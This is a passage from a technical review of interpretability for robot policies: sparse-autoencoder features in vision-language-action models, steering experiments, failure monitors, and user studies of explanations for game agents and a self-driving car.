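ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i has a direction u_i of length 1 and a scale γ_i, and α_i is how strongly it is active. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i α_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. For OpenVLA, the autoencoder had 16,384 features, with about 50 active at a time. Training uses no labels, so someone still has to work out what each feature represents.

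*Steering* tests whether a feature affects the robot's actions. The experimenter fixes the feature at a chosen value, puts the altered activation back into the network, and watches what the robot does.

Inserting the autoencoder can itself disable the robot. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced an activation in the middle of OpenVLA with a reconstruction that accounted for 99.9% of its variance. The success rate fell from 68% to zero, because small errors can push an action token to the wrong value and the mistakes accumulate. π0.5, with its continuous commands, still succeeded in at least 95% of attempts. For their experiments, Jin and colleagues therefore keep the original activation h and add only the change that the edit makes:

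h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

where Dec is the decoder, and z and z′ are the features before and after the edit.

### Quantities chosen in advance

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the naming problem by choosing in advance which quantities to decode. They trained linear decoders on four models to predict the arm's position, orientation, gripper state and commands, all of which have known values. On held-out data, R² was between 0.81 and 1.00 for position, between 0.53 and 0.99 for orientation, and much lower for the matching commands. High position scores are unsurprising for the models that receive measurements of the arm as inputs, but OpenVLA has to infer the position from the image.

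They then steered π0.5 with the same edit described above for decoders on walking robots, the smallest one that brings the decoder's estimate into a target range. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice. The "earlier method" comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, which used it to steer speed and direction in OpenVLA and π0, a predecessor of π0.5.

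| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Earlier method | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Take a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Take a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

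The earlier method made the bottle grasp worse and, in a separate simulated test, never got the arm to lift an object at least 20 centimetres. The smallest edit guarantees only that the decoder's estimate enters the target range, and the robot still gripped the rim in about a quarter of the mug trials.

These results are good for control, but they explain little about the environment because they mostly concern the arm's own state, commands and choices. The direction that made the robot take the banana came from a decoder that predicts which object the robot will pick up, so the direction may represent the choice without representing anything about the bananas or blenders that led to it.

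### General features and memorised episodes

A feature that seems to represent grasping may be active only in a handful of nearly identical demonstrations. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, distinguish such memorised features from general ones by measuring the share of training episodes in which a feature is ever active, how often it switches on per episode, how strong it gets, and how long it stays on. A feature that switches on briefly at each grasp in half of all episodes is probably general, while one that stays on through most of three similar episodes is probably memorised.

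The large majority of features were memorised, though larger and more varied training data produced more general ones. When Swann and colleagues steered general features, the robot's behaviour changed as the features' apparent meanings suggested, including in other tasks and scenes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) later reused their measures to compare these models with world-action models, which also predict future scenes.

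Ahmed and colleagues attribute the high share of memorised features partly to averaging all of a frame's activations into one before fitting the autoencoder. They instead fit their autoencoder to the activations of each image patch and word separately, and choose feature names from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper will close next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time that the feature fires. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes. For OpenVLA, these episodes included a task that was not used for fitting or naming.

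This is the best protection against memorised features in any of the studies. Depending on the set of tasks, 15 to 31 of OpenVLA's features had decision labels that still held at unseen starting positions, and 13 to 28 had state labels that did. No feature from an untrained copy and no individual neuron had a label that held. But the features whose labels held total at most 59 of 16,384, or under half a percent, so the two studies may disagree less than it seems. Some of the unlabelled features could still be general if they track something not on the list.

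### When a feature moves the arm the wrong way

Ahmed and colleagues steered OpenVLA with features named for 14 movements. For 12 of these, fixing one feature at a high value raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Raising other features to the same multiple of their maximum, or using random vectors of equal size, never increased that share by more than 8 percentage points.

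On π0.5, the feature named for movement in the +x direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while random features left it at 48%. A feature that correlated with −x, but too unreliably to be named, raised the share of +x steps to 100%, and the robot then failed every task. Ahmed and colleagues maintain that the name is correct because it identifies the right axis, and they found the same reversal in decoders trained with labels. But an engineer who used the name to predict an edit's effect would get the direction wrong.

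For example, suppose the command is a = 3h₁ − h₂, and h₁ and h₂ are always equal in normal operation. Then a = 2h₂, so h₂ predicts the command perfectly, but raising h₂ alone lowers the command.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, allow for this problem by choosing the sign of each edit by trial. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish π0.5's activations in successful and failed attempts, and steered along the resulting directions. On 15 simulated tasks with altered scenes or object positions, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. On some tasks, success fell steadily as they made the edit stronger, so they tried the opposite sign. If the sign has to be found by trial, the direction is useful for improving the robot but doesn't explain its failures.

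### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues look for features whose activity changes at important moments in a task. They find these moments by approximating the arm's path with as few straight lines as possible and taking the points where the lines meet. They then group similar moments by camera image, robot state and progress through the task. A separate model labels some of the groups with phases such as "approach", "contact" and "release".

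The contact label doesn't come from a contact or force measurement. If an object slips without changing the arm's path, the method doesn't register an event. Jin and colleagues leave contact, force and object motion to future work.

To test the features, they set one at a time to zero. This table gives the average success rates for three places in the models:

| Where the feature is | No edit | Changes at events | Most active over the task | Random |
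|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event features clearly matter more than features that are merely very active. In the action expert, removing any highly ranked feature stops the robot from working, so the result doesn't link a feature to a particular event. In both, removing features chosen for one task does about as much damage on other tasks. These features are probably part of what the robot needs for almost any movement.

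Milder edits gave more specific results. Raising one feature to 1.5 times its normal activity made the arm lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher, and the arm completed all 20 trials. Another feature added 6.1 centimetres in a different task, and the arm succeeded in all 30 trials. That feature came from the random comparison group, so the ranking had left out a feature that clearly affected the arm.

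In a test on real hardware, a robot arm had to approach a cluster of either red or yellow chips. The researchers balanced the layouts so that the robot couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised path. Suppressing selected features in a late layer left the arm farther from the target cluster. The features could carry the target's colour or location, or they could only help the arm reach.

### Detecting and explaining failures

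Ahmed and colleagues also use their named features to monitor the robot. The monitor records which features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. It raises an alarm when the pattern resembles earlier failures. On π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor using the full activations caught 95% of failures, with false alarms in 6% of successful attempts. On a real arm, the main versions of both monitors could not be distinguished from chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds.

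In its basic form, the alarm's score is a weighted sum, so it divides exactly into contributions from each concept. A language model turns the largest contributions into a note, for instance that the policy selected the action of closing the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach. But the alarm is a separate model that learned which patterns accompany failure, so a feature can contribute a great deal to the score without having caused the robot to fail.

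The notes were much less accurate than the alarms. They gave the correct failure type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule using the same record got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited list of concepts. Another weakness is that the notes use a feature's inactivity as evidence that the policy did not represent a concept. A feature has to fire in only 5% of the cases where a concept is true to be named after it, so its inactivity may be very weak evidence. On the real arm, linear decoders found every concept on the list, including many that had no named feature.

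*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also compares features between successes and failures, and finds some that are selectively active in failures it calls state hallucination. That association alone does not show whether such a feature causes the failure or results from it.

### Reaching for where an object used to be

Fine-tuned models often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ask whether the models aim for the object or for where it was during training. They argue that steering a single feature can't answer this, because the object usually appears in the same place in the training data.

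The researchers recorded activations while a robot did one task and inserted them while it faced another. In simulation, π0.5's commands were then closer to those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time, leaving out near-ties. The figure was only 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, whose structure differs from π0.5's. A real arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random edits of the same size produced the recorded task once in 48 trials. The researchers also moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it grasped the wrong block or closed on empty air.

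The experiment by Grant and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the model has a motor program tied to fixed coordinates and that this explains its brittleness. They replaced the activations in the last two layers of the action expert with recorded ones, for every command and at every step. These layers are close to the output, so they may contain little except the commands themselves. Replaying those commands would send any robot to the old position, even one that had tracked the object perfectly during the recording. Without the inserted activations, the policy did go to the moved object.

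Their experiments with instructions are more informative. A linear decoder could identify the type of instruction from each model's late layers with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, succeeded in 96% of attempts on tasks where the scene made the goal clear, but only 12% where it didn't. So the models encoded the type of instruction they received, but how much the instruction affected the robot's actions depended on the scene.

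### Steering drones around cameras they can't detect

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, apply sparse autoencoders to a policy that learned by reinforcement learning and is not a vision-language-action model. The policy flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals. Each drone receives its own state and goal, the relative positions of its two nearest neighbours, and the distances to nearby obstacles. The experiments did not vary wind.

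They selected features that correlated with a desired behaviour, then trained a second network, also by reinforcement learning, to edit them. At each step, this network replaces a feature's value ℓ with mℓ + c, choosing m and c to suit the situation. When the drones had to fly in squares of four, the editing reduced the average error in their spacing from 28.0% to 8.6%, and 98.5% of flights had no collisions. The edited policy ran on real Crazyflie drones without further training.

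Steering a single feature by a fixed amount failed on the same task. The spacing error rose to 46.6%, only 22.3% of flights were free of collisions, and no drone reached its goal safely. Therefore, even if a feature correlates with good formation flying, steering it may not be a simple way to produce good formation flying.

The researchers also added surveillance cameras, which were absent when the policy was trained, and gave information about them only to the second network. That network's edits reduced the drones' exposure to the cameras by about two thirds, although the original policy had no input from which it could represent a camera. The edited features correlated with quantities such as speed, sideways motion and distance from obstacles, but someone who saw only the edits and the flights might conclude that these features represented cameras. Successful steering therefore can't show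 that a feature represents the thing in the environment that the robot appears to respond to.

### How far an edit departs from normal operation

Like a masked input, a large edit can put a network in a state it never meets in normal use. The studies limit or check their edits in different ways:

| Study | Size of the edit | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 1.5 times the feature's highest recorded value | Other features, random directions |
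| Jin and colleagues | 0 to 2 times the feature's current value | Random active features |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Smallest that moves the estimate into range | Reworded instructions, earlier method |
| Lei and colleagues | 3% to 20% of the activation's length | Unsteered policy, other steering methods |
| Grant and colleagues | Whole activations from another episode | Random directions, no edit |
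| Das and colleagues | m from 0.5 to 10, c from −0.1 to 0.1 | Fixed edits, edits without the autoencoder |

Comparing a feature with random directions controls for the size of an edit, but doesn't show that the feature matters at its usual strength. At every step, Ahmed and colleagues held features above any value they had recorded, so their results show what a feature can make the arm do, but not whether it normally does so. Reducing a feature from its current value towards zero tests this better, but Jin and colleagues found that success in the action expert changed abruptly over a narrow range of strengths.

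### From a feature to a cause in the environment

Some features appear to represent the surroundings. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found a feature that correctly identified which image patches showed the basket 92% of the time, compared with 9% for a guess based on the patch's position. But they steered only features for decisions, such as moving left or closing the gripper, and found that these affect the arm. Nobody has shown that the features representing the surroundings lead to the features for decisions.

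To test whether a feature represents the object or the action, an experimenter could place the bowl under the gripper but instruct the robot to open a drawer. A feature for "gripper near bowl" should still be active, while one for "gripper will close next" should not. The experimenter could then return to the original task and silence the "near bowl" feature at the moment of the grasp. If the gripper stays open and the arm otherwise moves normally, the policy probably uses that feature to decide when to close.

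To test whether a feature represents a hidden factor such as weight, an experimenter could use two identical-looking cups, one of them filled with lead. The feature's activation should be the same for both cups until the arm starts to lift. Any difference after that might only reflect the arm's lower position under the heavier load, so the experimenter would also need to test the empty cup with the arm held equally low.

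## Whether explanations help people predict a controller

Even if an experimenter proved that one feature in a robot's network represents the weight of a cup and controls the robot's grip, the person supervising the robot might be no better at predicting when it will drop the cup. To test whether explanations help, experimenters can show people how a controller behaves, explain its actions to some of them, and ask all of them what it will do next.

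### Predicting an agent in a strategy game

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that plays a simplified version of the war game StarCraft II. The agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train soldiers or attack. The researchers hand-drew a graph of how these actions affect nine quantities, such as the number of barracks and of destroyed enemy units. All nine belong to the agent's recorded state, so none is a hidden factor. While the agent trained, they fitted regression models to estimate the size of each effect.

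To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the graph from that action to the agent's goals. It reports only the first step, more depots, and the last, more destroyed enemy units and buildings. To explain why the agent didn't build barracks, the program works out the conditions in which barracks would have been the better choice and reports how they differ from the actual ones. In one example, the agent had one depot and barracks would have been better with three, so the program answers that the agent was aiming for more depots.

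These explanations describe what an action is good for in the game, but the policy may have chosen it for another reason. As a check, Madumal and colleagues used the regression models to predict the agent's actions. The best accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft, but only 56.9% for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker takes continuous commands, as most robots do, and the method can't yet handle these accurately.

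For the human study, the researchers recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly among four groups. The participants watched five short clips of the game, and those in the three groups with explanations could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

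| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Which quantity the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, with extra detail | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

The group without explanations did hardly better than someone who always answered "I don't know", which would score 8. Counting only correct answers, people given the simpler causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people given none. Their lead over each of the first two groups was statistically significant, but the lead of the group given extra detail was not.

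The participants' opinions only partly matched their scores. They rated the causal explanations as more complete and more satisfying than those in the second row, but their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly. Trust didn't change significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it isn't, unchanged trust is a good result, because an explanation should raise trust only in a controller that deserves it.

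A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began by asking 30 people to explain the agents' behaviour. Most of their 240 explanations mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible. The researchers added such later actions to their program's explanations and tested them on 90 people in three scenarios, including a search and rescue task. The new explanations led to better results than two older kinds.

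### Actions computed from similar examples

The game explanations come from a model separate from the policy. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, instead made the explanation part of the agent. Their *prototype-wrapper network* (PW-Net) keeps most of a trained agent's network but replaces its last layer with a comparison to *prototypes*, which are example situations that people have chosen. One test task is Car Racing, a simulated drive around a track. The agent receives images of the track, so the bends it has to react to are visible.

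PW-Net computes an action in four steps:

1. The original network's encoder turns the current image s into a list of numbers, z = f(s).
2. For each action i and each of its prototypes j, a separate linear layer turns z into a new list, z_ij.
3. The network measures the distance d between z_ij and the prototype p_ij, and converts it into a similarity, log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where ε is a small constant.
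4. The action is the weighted sum a_i = Σ_j W′_ij · similarity_ij, with weights W′ that people have set.

Only the linear layers in the second step need training, and they learn to reproduce the original agent's actions.

In a made-up example, steering has two prototypes, a left-hand bend with weight −0.2 and a right-hand bend with weight 0.2. Negative values steer left, and ε is 0.01. If the squared distance is 0.1 to the left-hand bend and 9 to the right-hand one, the similarities are 2.30 and 0.10. The steering command is −0.2 · 2.30 + 0.2 · 0.10 = −0.44. The explanation "It steered left because this is like that left-hand bend" then accurately describes the last step of the calculation.

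Kenny, Tucker and Shah report that PW-Net performs no worse than the original agents. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, reran it and found the same in Car Racing, where it scored 218.6 against the original's 218.4. In the Atari game Pong, however, it scored about a tenth lower than the original (10.7 against 11.9) and chose the same move only 89% of the time.

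Choosing the prototypes also takes people's time, and several researchers have tried to automate it. When a variant of PW-Net learned its own prototypes and weights, its score in Car Racing fell to 112. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the drop to learning the prototypes and the actions together, so they select the prototypes beforehand from recorded states. But that variant also had only one layer in place of the many in the second step. Borzillo and colleagues' version also learns both together with a single shared layer, and it scored 219.4. It starts from prototypes found by grouping similar states, so the variant's low score may instead be due to a poor starting point.

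Vamshi and Yang describe PW-Net as post-hoc, while Kenny, Tucker and Shah call it interpretable by design. "Interpretable by design" fits the last layer, where the comparison with prototypes produces the action. But the encoder is still the original black box, so a driver shown a matching prototype image of a bend can't tell whether the network matched the bend's curve, the car's speed or the colour of the grass. The image may not help when the factor is hidden. A photograph of a drone holding its position in a crosswind shows a tilted drone, and someone would have to add the label "wind".

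In their user study, Kenny, Tucker and Shah found that PW-Net supported better task performance and *trust calibration* than standard explanations or a black box. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system where it works and not where it fails. Calibrated trust is a more useful target than high trust, which the game study measured.

### A real car that reports concepts

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) then adapted the method to a self-driving car from the company Motional. They replaced the prototypes with named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and called the result a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. The car's sensors detect vehicles and cyclists, so these factors are measured.

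The car's planner considers 146 possible trajectories, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the best. It learned the scoring from 80 hours of human driving. In CW-Net, a classifier gives every trajectory a value for each of eight or ten concepts, and a new final layer computes the score from these values alone. The dashboard shows the concepts for the chosen trajectory. In simulation, the car's driving differed by less than 1% from before.

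In three situations on private test grounds, the safety driver had a wrong idea of what the car was doing:

- The car kept stopping just before a zone for picking up passengers, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The display indicated "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, that reading fell and the car drove on.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone while the display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again.
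- The car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and began the next tests at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

The cyclist case is the best argument for such a display, because the fault didn't show in the car's behaviour. The cone test is also a proper intervention, and it ruled out the driver's theory. But it doesn't confirm that the planner stopped because of the "stopped vehicle" concept, since something else at that spot could have caused both the reading and the stop.

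The researchers call the explanations causally faithful because the final layer receives only the concept values. Those values therefore determine the choice, but their names may be wrong. On held-out data, the concepts were correct in only 23% of the cases where the classifier reported them. The planner still drives as well as before, so the values probably carry information that their names don't describe. The training encourages this because it rewards the classifier both for naming concepts correctly and for helping to choose the original planner's trajectory. The displayed concepts also don't fully explain the decision, which depends on how the chosen trajectory's concepts differ from those of the other 145.

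The explanation for the parked cars came from a different version, in which the original planner drove and a classifier ran beside it. That classifier is a decoder, and the car would have driven the same way without it. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this version may be less faithful. The driver found it just as useful, a small example of how an explanation can help people without affecting the decision.

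### From changing people's minds to improving their predictions

To test the explanations on more people, the researchers showed videos of the three situations to 120 US adults online. One group received CW-Net's explanations, while the other was told only that the car had learned from human experts. Everyone rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

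This shows that the explanations persuaded people, but the study didn't ask them to predict anything. If the researchers had blamed the stop at the cone on a pothole, agreement with the cone theory would probably have fallen too. They sensibly didn't ask about the correct belief, because the explanation nearly states it and people might have repeated it. But a third group given a plausible false explanation would have shown how much of the effect depended on the explanation being true.

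The final version of the research, published in *Nature* in September 2026, includes tests of prediction. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, from MIT News, reports that people in larger online studies, which used situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, predicted the car's behaviour significantly better with CW-Net's explanations. *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, from The Rundown AI, adds that a separate study with 99 people found that predictions also improved in surprising events, and that researchers have not established whether the system reduces crashes.

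Prediction is a much better measure than agreement. The public-road recordings are limited, though, because a person was driving. The planner's choices had no effect on what happened next, so the recordings can't show where a series of its own decisions would have taken the car. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, also says that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. A display that reveals faults is more useful for such a planner than for one that rarely fails.

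### False explanations that work and true ones that don't

An unfaithful explanation can still lead people to accurate predictions. Suppose a drone's controller has no information about wind and only corrects errors in position. An operator who believes that it "senses the wind and leans into it" will predict its lean correctly on almost every flight, because wind is what usually pushes the drone out of position. The operator will be wrong when a faulty position sensor makes the drone lean in calm air. A study that leaves out such faults would not show that the explanation is false.

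Conversely, a correct attribution can lead people to a wrong prediction. With wind and an obstacle present, the toy drone's command was −1.9, and the wind's Shapley value was −1.2. An operator would naturally subtract the Shapley value from the command and expect −0.7 without the wind. The actual command would be −0.5, because a Shapley value isn't the effect of removing a factor.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) examined image classifiers that learn their own prototypes. In its user study, people did not consider many of these prototypes useful for understanding the classifier. A network can base its decisions on an example that means nothing to a person, so there is reason to be careful about automating the choice of prototypes in PW-Net.

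### Testing wind and obstacle attributions on operators

Nobody has tested the docking ship's displays or AWaVO's wind curves on the people who would use them. A study of such attributions should first check them against the controller, before involving any operators. In a simulator, the researchers could overwrite the controller's wind estimate or remove an obstacle, and keep only the attributions that correctly predict how the command changes. Without this check, a poor result with operators could mean either that they can't use attributions or that these attributions were wrong.

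The comparison groups matter as much as the task. An operator who sees an action attributed to wind also learns that it is windy, which is useful by itself, so one group should see the wind speed and the distances to obstacles without any attribution. Another group should see attributions taken from a different flight. If the real attributions help no more than the plain readings, the readings are enough. Operators are not benefiting from the attributions' accuracy if the mismatched ones help just as much.

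Operators would then predict the drone's path over the next few seconds, and what it would do if the wind dropped or the obstacle were gone. The simulator can supply the correct answers to both. Wind and obstacles should vary independently across the test flights, because otherwise operators could do well by learning that cluttered streets are windy. Some flights should combine the two in ways the operators haven't seen, and some should include a faulty sensor.

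The researchers should also record how quickly and how confidently operators make each prediction, because an operator has little time and may be confidently wrong. Finally, they should let the operators take control. Suppose the drone would crash on 10 of 100 flights without intervention. One group of operators takes over on 30 flights, including 9 of the 10 that would crash, and another group takes over on 12, including 8 of the 10. The first group prevents one more crash but interrupts 21 safe flights instead of 4. Both groups might give the drone the same trust rating on a questionnaire, so the researchers would see this difference only in the operators' decisions.
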